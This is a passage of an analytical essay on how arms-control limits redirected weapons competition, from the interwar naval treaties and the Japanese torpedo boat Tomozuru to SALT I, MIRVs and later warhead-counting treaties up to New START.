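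Without the treaty, the Brooklyn-type cruisers would probably have had 8-inch guns. The US Navy's General Board disliked light cruisers and would have preferred to build only heavy ones, but firing trials changed its mind. Each 6-inch gun could fire eight to ten rounds a minute, with a new 130-pound shell. At the lower rate, fifteen guns would fire 15,600 pounds of shells a minute. A cruiser with nine 8-inch guns and 250-pound shells would need to fire all its guns about seven times a minute to match that. The 8-inch gun had advantages, including range, but by this measure the treaty's exchange rate overvalued the heavy cruiser. The United States built nine Brooklyn-type ships, including two of a modified design.

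### Ships too small to count

The Washington treaty counted an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons. In November 1929 Japan laid down *Ryūjō*, a carrier of about 8,000 tons, which would not have counted against Japan's 81,000-ton allowance. Five months later the London treaty changed the definition to cover any ship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". This removed the main reason to build such small carriers. *Ryūjō*, which was still under construction, now counted in full. It entered service in 1933 with room for 48 aircraft.

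The London treaty also left a gap for smaller ships. It exempted all warships of up to 600 tons from its limits. Ships between 600 and 2,000 tons were exempt only if they had no torpedoes, no more than four guns above 3 inches and a top speed of no more than 20 knots. A navy that wanted extra torpedo craft therefore had to keep each one to 600 tons or less.

Kobayashi's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru* describes how the Japanese navy planned a 1,000-ton destroyer in 1931 but cancelled it because it lacked the treaty tonnage. The navy instead designed the Chidori class, which it called torpedo boats. It asked for a speed of 30 knots, three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, the armament of a small destroyer. Designers saved weight with welding and light alloys, but the heavy weapons sat high in the ship. After the launch of *Chidori*, the shipyard found that the ship was 30 tons overweight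 and its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres higher than planned. On trial at 28 knots, it rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn. The yard added bulges to the sides, and the navy accepted the ship after further trials.

*Tomozuru*, the third of the class, joined the fleet at the end of February 1934. It capsized in the early hours of 12 March while returning from an exercise in rough weather. A hundred men died and sixteen survived. The ship had a full load of torpedoes but little of the fuel and water that would have steadied it. After an inquiry, the navy modified ships throughout the fleet and reworked the designs of those still under construction.

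Kobayashi blames the officers who demanded so many weapons and the shipbuilders who agreed, and treats the treaty as a background cause. That seems fair, because the treaty gave Japan a reason to build very small ships but did not require it to arm them like destroyers. The navy had also built ships too lightly before 1930. In 1935 a storm broke the bows off Japanese destroyers of a type that had been in service since 1928.

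### How much the limits added

The London Treaty's role in these changes is clearer than the Washington Treaty's role in the cruiser race of the 1920s. Navies were already planning large cruisers with 8-inch guns before 1922, but until 1930 any navy that built a 10,000-ton cruiser gave it 8-inch guns rather than 6-inch ones. The Chidori class is linked even more directly to the limits, since Japan designed it after running out of tonnage for destroyers. The evidence on aircraft is weaker. Japan's 1931 programme expanded its naval air service to 14 air groups, which no treaty limited, but aircraft were improving fast and the navy would have wanted more of them anyway.

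The quantities were small, however. Light cruisers came out of a fixed allowance, so a navy that built bigger ones could build fewer. By Hall's figures, the three navies had about a million tons of cruisers built or under construction in 1926. Their allowances for the end of 1936 add up to 871,000 tons, or 13 per cent less. Many of the ships in the earlier total were old and would have been retired anyway, so the treaty did not cause the whole reduction. But it did stop the growth in total tonnage that the Washington Treaty had allowed. Japan ordered only four of the twenty torpedo boats it had planned. The four totalled at most 2,400 tons, compared with a destroyer allowance of 105,500 tons.

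The treaty settled most of the quarrel between Britain and the United States. Hall argues that the naval treaties let Britain hand over its naval supremacy gracefully, by calling it "parity", so that few people noticed. The naval treaties did much less for relations with Japan.

The negotiators knew about the gap for large light cruisers, which the British had tried to close at Geneva. They also seem to have considered small ships, since they barred torpedoes and high speed for exempt ships above 600 tons. They apparently assumed that nobody could build a smaller ship dangerous enough to matter, and the case of *Tomozuru* suggests that this was nearly true.

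### Japan's withdrawal

The London limits were due to expire on 31 December 1936, and the parties had promised to meet in 1935 to replace them. The Washington treaty would continue unless a signatory gave notice. *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State* reports that in September 1934 Japan's foreign minister told an American diplomat in Tokyo that the Washington treaty should lapse, but that Japan had "no intention whatever" of building a navy equal to the British or American one.

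Talks in London that autumn failed, and on 29 December Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty on the same day as the London one. *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935) prints the formal letter. In a separate note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained the decision by saying that Japan wanted to end the system of ratios and to abolish "aggressive war vessels" or limit them as far as possible. The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) called Japan's claim to be acting for peace and disarmament disingenuous "to the point of hypocrisy", because Japan could have proposed lower limits at the coming conference without leaving the treaty.

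When the conference met in December 1935, Japan proposed to abolish battleships and carriers and asked for equality in cruisers and smaller ships. Britain and the United States would not change the ratios, and the Japanese delegation left.

In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty, which dropped limits on total tonnage and kept only those on individual ships. It limited new cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns. It also banned capital ships of less than 17,500 tons, so that no signatory could build another 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns and classify it as a small battleship. After fourteen years, the negotiators had closed the gap that produced the treaty cruiser, but Japan was not part of the agreement. Several of the treaty's limits could also be relaxed. For example, it reduced battleship guns to 14 inches only if all five Washington powers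 joined by April 1937. Japan did not join, so the limit went back to 16 inches.

### Why the system ended

Shifting competition into the gaps in the treaties did little to end the treaty system. Japan had exploited those gaps as eagerly as any other power, and it left because the ratios allowed it a smaller navy than Britain or the United States. The United States had answered the Japanese cruiser *Mogami* with the Brooklyn class without breaking the treaty.

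Unequal ratios are a better explanation for Japan's departure, though not a complete one. Japan had about 70 per cent of American tonnage in the smaller classes, the share its own planners had said they needed. But it had only 60 per cent in capital ships, and it would have fallen back towards 60 per cent in heavy cruisers once the Americans finished their last ships after 1936. That was a good military reason to leave when it did, but it doesn't explain why Japan then asked for full equality or why it would not accept a ratio in between.

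Japan resented the ratios, but the change in its foreign policy explains more of its decision to end the naval treaty, because it made a compromise much harder to reach. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations. According to a telegram of late December 1934 in U.S. State Department files, Japan had every legal right to end the naval treaty but had acted illegally in breaking the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, whose signatories had promised to respect China's territory. A government that was breaking up the wider settlement in Asia had little reason to accept a permanent second place at sea, even on fairly good terms.

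Hall concludes more broadly that the breakdown showed how vulnerable a system of limits is when it does not cover every important country and every important weapon. The events of the 1930s support his point about countries better than his point about weapons. Italy laid down two new battleships in 1934, and France followed in 1935. Germany had begun one before Britain agreed in 1935 to let it build up to 35 per cent of British naval strength. The pause in battleship building could hardly have lasted even if Japan had stayed in the system.

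Critics later blamed the treaties for leaving the United States unprepared for the Second World War. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, replied in his memoirs that Congress and the President had held back shipbuilding after 1930, with public support. Stimson was defending his own treaty, but the building plans support him. Arms Control Wonk reports that in 1936 the United States did not plan to reach until 1942 the strength that the treaty allowed, so the limits can't have been what held back construction. Naval Gazing argues that the limits helped the American and British navies, because they gave admirals a target to present to governments that were cutting everything else.

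Stimson's reply is weaker for heavy cruisers. The treaty's limit on them was below what Congress had authorised, so it did hold the United States back, and it pushed the navy into building the light cruisers that its admirals had not wanted.

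## The SALT I launcher freeze and the growth of multiple warheads

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for missiles that could shoot down incoming warheads. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range offensive missiles for five years, while the two governments tried to negotiate a fuller agreement. Unlike the naval treaties, which had counted whole ships, including their guns, SALT I counted silos and submarine tubes but not the warheads on the missiles inside them. By 1972 the United States was already putting several warheads on a single missile.

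### What the agreement froze

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both sides from starting new fixed ICBM silos after 1 July 1972 but let them finish those already under construction. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) puts the resulting ceilings at 1,054 launchers for the United States and 1,607 for the Soviet Union.

The limits on submarines were looser. The United States had 656 launch tubes and could go up to 710. The Soviet Union had 740 in service or under construction and could go up to 950, but each tube above 740 had to replace an older launcher, such as a pre-1964 ICBM launcher.

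The agreement did not limit bombers or the number or accuracy of warheads on a missile. It also left out ICBMs on mobile launchers. The American delegation had wanted to ban these but dropped the demand six days before the signing, and instead declared that deploying them would be "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement.

American officials expected trouble over the unequal numbers. They could reply that the Soviet Union was building launchers and the United States was not, so a freeze would stop only Soviet construction. Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress, thought this would persuade about 5 per cent of the public and that the rest would ask why the United States had no launcher programme of its own.

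### How one missile attacks several targets

An ordinary missile's rockets burn for a few minutes, and its warhead then coasts through space to its target. A MIRVed missile also carries a small extra stage, called the post-boost vehicle, with its own guidance and engine. This stage steers onto a path towards the first target and releases a warhead. It then changes its speed and direction slightly and releases the next one, which lands somewhere else.

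Some missiles of the period used a simpler system that dropped several warheads in a cluster around a single target. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon in June 1969 that one American interceptor could destroy all three warheads in a Soviet cluster, but that a single interceptor could not destroy all the warheads from an American missile with MIRVs.

MIRVs change how many missile silos a surprise attack can destroy. In a hypothetical example, two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. Two warheads aimed at the same silo have a 91 per cent chance of destroying it.

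| | Missiles the attacker fires | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead per missile, one aimed at each of 500 silos | 500 | 500 | 650 |
| One warhead per missile, one aimed at each of 1,000 silos | 1,000 | 0 | 300 |
| Ten warheads per missile, two aimed at each of 1,000 silos | 200 | 800 | 90 |

An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each uses up more missiles than it destroys and is left with fewer than its opponent. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker uses a fifth of its missiles to destroy nine-tenths of the other side's. Each government would therefore have a reason to fire first in a crisis. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, called the land-based MIRVed missile a "good killer, but not a good survivor".

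The calculation depends on accurate warheads and fixed targets. A submarine at sea is hard to find, so MIRVs on submarines mainly strengthen a country's ability to retaliate. In 1969 they also posed little threat to silos. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy told Nixon that submarines could not navigate precisely enough for their new MIRVed missile, Poseidon, to hit such hardened targets.

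### The American debate in 1969

President Johnson had authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965, partly as a precaution against Soviet missile defences and partly as a cheap way to add firepower. The Soviet Union began building a defensive system around Moscow the next year. Several warheads per missile would be harder for such a system to stop, so each new Soviet interceptor strengthened the case for MIRVs. The United States first flight-tested them on 16 August 1968. Arms talks were due to begin that autumn, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia prevented them.

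When Nixon took office in January 1969, a ban on MIRVs still looked possible. By June the United States had flown seven tests of MIRVs on its Minuteman missile and planned another 21 over the following year. Senator Edward Brooke asked Nixon to propose a halt to testing. Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the chosen leader of the American delegation, proposed a broader plan called "Stop Where We Are", which would have frozen ICBM launchers and banned MIRVs and missile defences. Smith argued that if the Soviet Union stopped building defences, the United States would lose its main reason for MIRVs.

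Smith's agency also warned that the Soviet Union would copy the weapon. It predicted that by 1978 the largest Soviet missile could carry eight warheads, so 400 of these missiles could aim 3,200 warheads at American silos. A Soviet missile with eight warheads, the SS-18, entered service in 1974, somewhat earlier than the agency had predicted.

Nixon's National Security Council discussed the idea in mid-June. *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, shows that Nixon dismissed the freeze as "a gimmick" useful only for propaganda. He asked Wheeler whether MIRVs mattered mainly because they could hit more targets. Wheeler agreed, and said a pause in testing would leave the United States with single warheads. Smith asked whether both countries would be better off in ten years if both had MIRVs. He thought both would be worse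 off, because the larger Soviet missiles could carry more. Laird said a case could be made that a ban would affect the two sides about equally.

Smith made his best-known argument a month later. Kieninger dates it to June 1969 in his text and attributes it to a National Security Council meeting in a footnote. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, Smith was speaking on 17 July to a lower-level committee that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, chaired. Kissinger had asked why a broad agreement would be better than a narrow one. Smith replied that if you leave some weapons unlimited, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels" and may fool yourself that you have achieved something. He added two more reasons:

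- Even a narrow agreement would recognise the Soviet Union as an equal, and the United States should get more for that than a freeze on ICBMs.
- The more weapons an agreement restricted, the sooner the United States would notice cheating, because any change at all would be suspicious.

At the end of the meeting, Kissinger repeated Smith's point about the arms race as the main argument for a broad agreement. The negotiators therefore understood the gap almost three years before they signed. The Joint Chiefs would not accept either of the two options that included a MIRV ban, and Nixon sided with them. When exploratory talks opened in Helsinki that November, Nixon did not allow the American delegation to raise MIRVs, and the Soviet delegates did not raise them either.

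### Two proposals for a ban

Congress still wanted a ban on MIRVs, and the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution calling for a halt to new deployments. In April 1970 the United States formally proposed a ban, and the Soviet Union replied with its own proposal.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
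| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each government's plan left it free to do what it most needed. The Americans had nearly finished testing MIRVs, so under their own plan they could have kept making and storing them, while the Soviet Union could not have tested any. The Soviet plan would have let Soviet engineers catch up through testing, but the Americans would have had to stop making and deploying a weapon that was almost ready. Nobody could have checked from outside whether a factory was making MIRVs.

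Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed their proposal to satisfy Congress and to fail in the talks, insisting on inspection because they knew the Soviet Union would refuse it. The documents he cites support this. John McCloy, who chaired an official advisory committee on arms control, complained to Nixon in June that critics could fairly call the American offer unreasonable. He warned that the government was heading for an agreement that "almost insures a new round of arms competition". Smith had asked in May for more freedom to explore how the Soviet side would react to changes in the American position, according to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

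### Whether verification was the obstacle

At the July 1969 meeting, the CIA's representative said everyone agreed that satellites and other outside monitoring could not verify a ban on deploying MIRVs. Verifying a ban would have required inspectors. McCloy recalled an older study in which American officials and members of Congress had been reluctant to allow such inspections at home, but had not had to decide because the Soviet Union kept refusing inspections.

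A ban on flight tests was much easier to check. Neither military was likely to rely on a complicated new system that it had never flown, and radar and satellites could observe the flights. McCloy's committee and Kissinger's scientific advisers concluded that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. Wheeler worried that the Soviet Union might hide its tests by using shorter-range missiles. But Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, thought the United States could probably detect, in time, any cheating large enough to alter the balance.

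American officials also worried that the Soviet Union had already done enough testing. Laird thought a ban might stop American testing just after the Soviet Union had moved ahead. They were wrong, because Soviet MIRV testing began only in the summer of 1973. A test ban in 1969 would have come after a handful of American test flights and four years before the first Soviet one.

Michael Krepon concludes in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that verification was not the main obstacle to a MIRV ban, and that American and Soviet officials wanted the freedom to build MIRVs. That seems right for 1969. But after the Americans finished their tests in the summer of 1970, a test ban would have restricted only the Soviet Union, and any ban that both sides could accept would have needed inspections that neither wanted.

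It's less clear that the Soviet Union would have agreed. In July 1969 Smith heard that Soviet officials thought a test ban could come quickly, but he dismissed this as probably gossip. William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I and thought it had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced both a MIRV ban and tight limits on missile defences through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviet Union to accept them.

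### How Kissinger defended the gap

On 15 June 1972, Nixon and Kissinger spoke to members of five congressional committees (Nixon Foundation, *RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction*, 2011). In Kieninger's account, Kissinger told them that the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States had a significant advantage. He was also confident that the American lead in warheads would last throughout the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

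So the administration used the gap to sell the agreement. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, made much the same case in a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. In *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's office listed the criticisms it thought likely, including that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs and that the agreements did nothing to reduce the offensive threat in the years ahead.

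Kissinger's prediction about the lead was correct for the five years it covered. The United States had about 2,000 more missile warheads than the Soviet Union at the end of 1972 and 3,300 more at the end of 1977, according to the figures in the next section. The lead then disappeared quickly, and the Soviet Union moved ahead in 1981. In 1974, after a later round of talks, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought "more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs. Krepon finds this lacking in candour because everyone involved had known what would happen, and the minutes of July 1969 support him.

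### Launchers and warheads from 1969 to 1987

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, published yearly estimates of both countries' forces. The figures below come from *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, by Norris, Arkin and Cochran. The American columns combine ICBMs and submarine missiles.

| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet ICBM launchers | Soviet ICBM warheads | Soviet submarine launchers | Soviet submarine warheads |
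|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,053 | 1,053 | 221 | 215 |
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1,361 | 1,361 | 317 | 311 |
| 1971 | 1,710 | 3,108 | 1,511 | 1,511 | 407 | 401 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 1,547 | 1,547 | 503 | 497 |
| 1975 | 1,710 | 6,112 | 1,587 | 1,917 | 771 | 771 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 1,433 | 2,383 | 972 | 1,286 |
| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 1,398 | 4,186 | 993 | 1,712 |
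| 1984 | 1,646 | 7,656 | 1,398 | 6,420 | 982 | 2,341 |
| 1987 | 1,640 | 7,932 | 1,392 | 6,426 | 968 | 2,999 |

In 1969 the United States had ten fewer warheads than launchers because ten Minuteman missiles carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, to broadcast launch orders during a war.

From 1972 to 1979 the number of American launchers did not change, while their warheads increased by 80 per cent. The number of Soviet ICBM launchers fell by a tenth, while their warheads nearly tripled. The balance would have looked stable to anyone who counted only launchers, the unit that SALT I limited.

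The Soviet Union traded ICBM launchers for submarine tubes, which nearly doubled in number. It had 1,398 ICBM launchers left in 1979, 209 fewer than the 1972 ceiling of 1,607, and the agreement allowed it to trade almost exactly that many for tubes. The 1979 total for submarine tubes is above the limit of 950, probably because it includes old missiles on diesel submarines, which the agreement did not count.

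The Pentagon's published totals are lower but follow the same pattern. At the start of 1980, it credited the United States with 9,200 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union with 6,000, including bomber weapons. Norris and colleagues give 10,800 and 6,601. They explain that the Pentagon kept its full figures secret and, in particular, published low numbers for the weapons on American bombers. Their own Soviet figures may be too high, because they assume that every MIRVed missile carried as many warheads as it could or as later limits allowed.

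### MIRVs before the freeze

The United States had MIRVs in service well before it signed SALT I. The first squadron of Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, became operational in North Dakota on 29 December 1970. During 1971 the navy's submarine warheads rose from 656 to 1,664. By the end of that year, the United States had 83 per cent more missile warheads than in 1969, on the same number of launchers.

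The pace of growth is also evidence against the treaty as a cause. American missile warheads increased by about 3,500 in the three years from 1971 to 1973 and by about 1,850 in the following six. Growth should have sped up after 1972 if the freeze had led the United States to add warheads. The number on ICBMs stopped rising in 1975, when the air force had 550 Minuteman IIIs.

The Americans had no launcher programme to redirect, either. They stopped adding launchers in 1967, when they had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine tubes. They chose MIRVs over more launchers five years before any treaty limited launcher numbers. Laird later attributed this choice to cost, since MIRVs were a relatively cheap way to strengthen the existing force and Congress was hostile to defence spending.

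Soviet plans were also well advanced. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee, to show that work on the three main MIRVed missiles, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, began in 1969 and 1970. Soviet officials fought over nuclear strategy in the late 1960s and early 1970s, a dispute that participants called the "small civil war". They decided to put multiple-warhead missiles in stronger silos, and planned for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s.

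Norris and colleagues estimate that the Soviet Union had 6,270 of these warheads in 1983, 6,420 in 1984 and almost the same number in 1987. It carried out its plan and then stopped, which suggests that the treaty had little effect on the total. This is less certain because the dispute ran into the early 1970s, when Soviet planners may already have expected a limit on launchers.

### How much the freeze added

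Kieninger argues the opposite, that SALT I "spurred the arms race" and made the Nixon administration put more resources into strategic weapons. But most of his evidence concerns the failure to ban MIRVs. It shows that a broader agreement could have slowed the race, but it doesn't show that the race would have been slower without any agreement.

The agreement's supporters in 1972 made the second comparison. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) reprints Senate testimony by William Van Cleave, a critic of SALT, who said they argued that the balance was still better than "a no-agreement case". They feared that without a freeze the Soviet Union would keep adding launchers. Krepon writes that it was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks. At 300 a year, it would have built another 1,500 missiles in five years, which could have carried 9,000 warheads at six per missile.

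That figure is almost certainly far too high. The number of Soviet ICBM launchers was already growing more slowly each year, by 308 in 1970, 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972. Podvig also finds that internal factors, not necessarily arms control, limited the size of the Soviet ICBM programme. The cost of converting silos was apparently the main reason the Soviet Union did not deploy more MIRVed missiles. The freeze may therefore have prevented some new silos, but probably not a thousand.

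The evidence is stronger for submarines. The Soviet Union added about 90 launch tubes a year both before and after it signed the agreement, then stopped at roughly the permitted level in 1978, which suggests that the limit worked. In 1977, as it neared the limit, the number of warheads on its submarines began to grow faster than the number of tubes. Here the figures come closest to showing redirection, although the Soviet navy would surely have wanted MIRVs anyway.

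The freeze may also have made MIRVs harder to give up. In his memoirs Kissinger called them "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers", and once the United States had accepted a lower ceiling on launchers, it needed them to defend the agreement at home. The ABM Treaty should have weakened the case for MIRVs, because it removed the Soviet defences they were supposed to overcome, but the programme continued. Krepon attributes this to the desire to match the growing Soviet missile force and to cover more targets, especially the other side's weapons.

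SALT I also left bombers unrestricted, but its limits on launchers did not automatically push effort into them. Norris and colleagues show that the American bomber force shrank from 457 aircraft in 1972 to 378 in 1979, while the number of weapons it carried stayed almost exactly the same. The Soviet long-range force stayed at 157 aircraft throughout, although this leaves out the Backfire, a bomber whose range the two governments disputed. Mobile ICBMs did not take the place of the limited launchers either. The Soviet Union began developing one in 1969 and planned to deploy about 260, but was not satisfied with it and agreed to give it up in the SALT II negotiations.

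Competition therefore concentrated on MIRVs instead of spreading evenly into everything the agreement left open. Both governments already wanted MIRVs, which gave them the most extra firepower for the money. The launcher freeze probably added little to the growth in warheads. The decision not to ban MIRVs, which the United States had largely made by the summer of 1970, mattered far more.

### How dangerous the Soviet warheads were

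By the late 1970s many American officials and analysts feared a "window of vulnerability". They thought the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own 1,400. With ten warheads each, those missiles would carry 2,100, about two for each American silo. The United States would still have had its submarines and bombers. But some critics of SALT II, the next agreement, argued that a president left with only these might not dare to retaliate against Soviet cities, because the Soviet Union could then attack American ones.

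The forecast depended heavily on accuracy. Engineers measure this by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If misses are equally likely in every direction, a warhead that must land within a distance R to destroy a silo has this chance of doing so:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

American intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles deployed from 1979 had a CEP of 220 to 280 metres. The Soviet test data that Podvig found show about 400 metres. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose that a warhead has to land within 330 metres of a silo, and that every missile works:

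| CEP | Chance with one warhead | Chance with two | US silos left out of 1,054 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 metres | 70% | 91% | about 95 |
| 400 metres | 38% | 61% | about 410 |

Podvig's own calculation also allows for missiles that fail and uses the actual mix of Soviet weapons. It suggests that the Soviet force did not reach the capability American intelligence had credited it with in 1981 until 1991, and then only barely. Even this may overstate Soviet capability, because the Soviet Union tested its missiles over about 6,300 kilometres, while those aimed at American silos would have had to travel 8,000 to 9,000, and accuracy usually gets worse with distance.

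American analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos, and therefore how many Soviet missiles would survive an American attack. They thought the silos could withstand a blast pressure of at least 5,000 pounds per square inch, but the strongest were built for 1,500, and about 40 per cent could withstand no more than 150.

Podvig argues that the Soviet Union was mainly trying to make sure it could retaliate. It spent heavily on stronger silos, missiles that could launch after a nearby nuclear explosion, and early-warning radars. It also developed a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate, but shelved it in 1980. This is fairly good evidence that the Soviet Union was not seeking a first strike, since a country planning one would have had little reason to give up such a weapon. The buildup was still not harmless. Podvig attributes it to the inertia of the Soviet arms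 industry and the lack of any means to restrain it. Accuracy, which SALT I did not limit, improved from about 700 metres on the first MIRVed missiles to 220 metres on those deployed in 1988.

The growth in warheads also changed American policy, even though the worst fears about it were wrong. Alarm about the Soviet programme helped to justify the new MX ICBM and the Trident II submarine missile. Smith had expected ten years of MIRVs to leave both countries worse off. By 1979 each had several thousand more warheads than when he made that prediction, and American planners believed their silos were nearly indefensible.

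## Later nuclear treaties that counted warheads

SALT I counted launchers while both countries were loading more warheads onto each missile. Over the next four decades, American and Soviet (later Russian) negotiators changed the counted unit three times, first to missiles with several warheads, then to a fixed number of warheads assigned to each type of missile, and finally to the warheads actually on each missile.

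### Vladivostok and SALT II

In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of a new treaty. Each side could have 2,400 delivery vehicles, which now included heavy bombers as well as missile launchers, and up to 1,320 systems with multiple warheads. According to the introduction printed with *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, the talks were then held up by disputes over whether the Soviet Backfire counted as a heavy bomber and how to treat cruise missiles, which are pilotless and fly on wings. One bomber can carry a dozen or more cruise missiles.

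President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Its text, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, set one ceiling inside another:

| What counted | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| ICBM and submarine launchers, heavy bombers and ballistic missiles launched from aircraft | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 |
| All MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with cruise missiles of more than 600 km range | 1,320 |
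| MIRVed missiles only | 1,200 |
| MIRVed ICBMs only | 820 |

The limit of 1,320 therefore covered bombers with cruise missiles as well as MIRVed missiles. A country with 1,200 MIRVed missiles could still have 120 of these bombers. The treaty allowed up to 20 cruise missiles on each bomber of an existing type, so the 120 bombers could carry 2,400.

SALT II also limited the number of warheads on each missile. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type. Each side could build one new type of ICBM, with at most ten warheads, and submarine missiles could carry at most fourteen. The rule mattered most for the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) describe a Russian video showing that a later version has room for fourteen warheads, though they think it carries at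 most ten, plus decoys. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, so going from ten warheads to fourteen on each would have added 1,232.

To tell which missiles had MIRVs, the negotiators relied on flight tests, which each side could watch from outside. They agreed that once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as MIRVed, even if it carried a single warhead. This rule overcounted MIRVed missiles but required no inspectors.

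The Senate never ratified the treaty, because Carter asked it to delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe the limits anyway, but President Reagan dropped that policy in May 1986. The number of Soviet ICBM warheads rose by half between 1979 and 1984, which the ceilings allowed. The Soviet Union could fill its 820 places with 308 SS-18s carrying ten warheads each and 512 SS-19s carrying six, for a total of 6,152 warheads, close to what its planners had intended since the early 1970s.

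### Kissinger's case for single warheads

By 1983 Henry Kissinger, who had defended the SALT I launcher freeze in 1972, thought this approach to arms control had failed. In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay for Time magazine, he argued that SALT had limited delivery vehicles just when warheads were becoming more numerous and more accurate, which made equal numbers of vehicles less and less relevant.

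Kissinger also thought cutting the number of missiles could make things worse. In May 1982 Reagan had proposed a limit of 2,500 land-based warheads on at most 400 launchers. Kissinger compared this with SALT II by dividing one side's land-based warheads by the other side's launchers. The last row of the table applies the same method to Kissinger's own proposal, at the lowest number he suggested.

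| | Attacker's land-based warheads | Launchers to hit | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | about 5,000 | 1,054 | 4.7 |
| Reagan's 1982 proposal | 2,500 | 400 | 6.3 |
| Single-warhead missiles | 500 | 500 | 1 |

Reagan's proposal would have halved the number of warheads but cut the number of targets by more than half, so an attacker could have aimed more warheads at each remaining target. If each missile carried only one warhead, an attacker would lose the advantage that multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) gave it.

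Kissinger therefore proposed eliminating multiple warheads within about ten years. Each side would have a small number of single-warhead missiles, perhaps as few as 500, in silos or on mobile launchers. He wanted the total to be the lowest that the other side could monitor, and he thought the United States could begin without an agreement.

His argument about submarines was weaker. He calculated that Reagan's limit of 2,500 to 3,000 warheads at sea would force the American fleet down from the 42 submarines SALT permitted to 15 or fewer, which would be easier to hunt. But he assumed that every missile would stay fully loaded, and a navy could keep more submarines by putting fewer warheads on each missile. Both countries later did this, though it left space on the missiles where they could add warheads again.

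### START I and START II

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 delivery vehicles. The two governments assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, such as ten for the SS-18, and inspectors could check that a missile carried no more than its assigned number.

The treaties counted bombers more generously than missiles. An American bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to twenty. A Soviet one counted as eight but could carry up to sixteen. A bomber with only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one. The discount was deliberate, because bombers take hours to reach their targets, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack, and they have to get past air defences that no treaty limited.

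START II, signed in January 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned ICBMs with more than one. The ban came close to what Kissinger had proposed for land-based missiles ten years earlier, though the treaty still allowed MIRVs on submarines. The Senate approved it in 1996. Russia's parliament approved it in 2000, conditional on the ABM Treaty remaining in force. The United States left that treaty in June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect.

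The United States switched to single-warhead ICBMs anyway. According to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, each American Minuteman III now carries one warhead, though it can carry more. Russia kept its MIRVs. The figures in *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* show that its ICBMs can carry 1,092 warheads, 1,012 of them on missiles that START II would have banned.

### One bomber force under four counting rules

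The 2010 New START treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed delivery vehicles and 800 delivery vehicles in total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. The two sides counted the warheads actually on each missile, but counted each bomber as one warhead.

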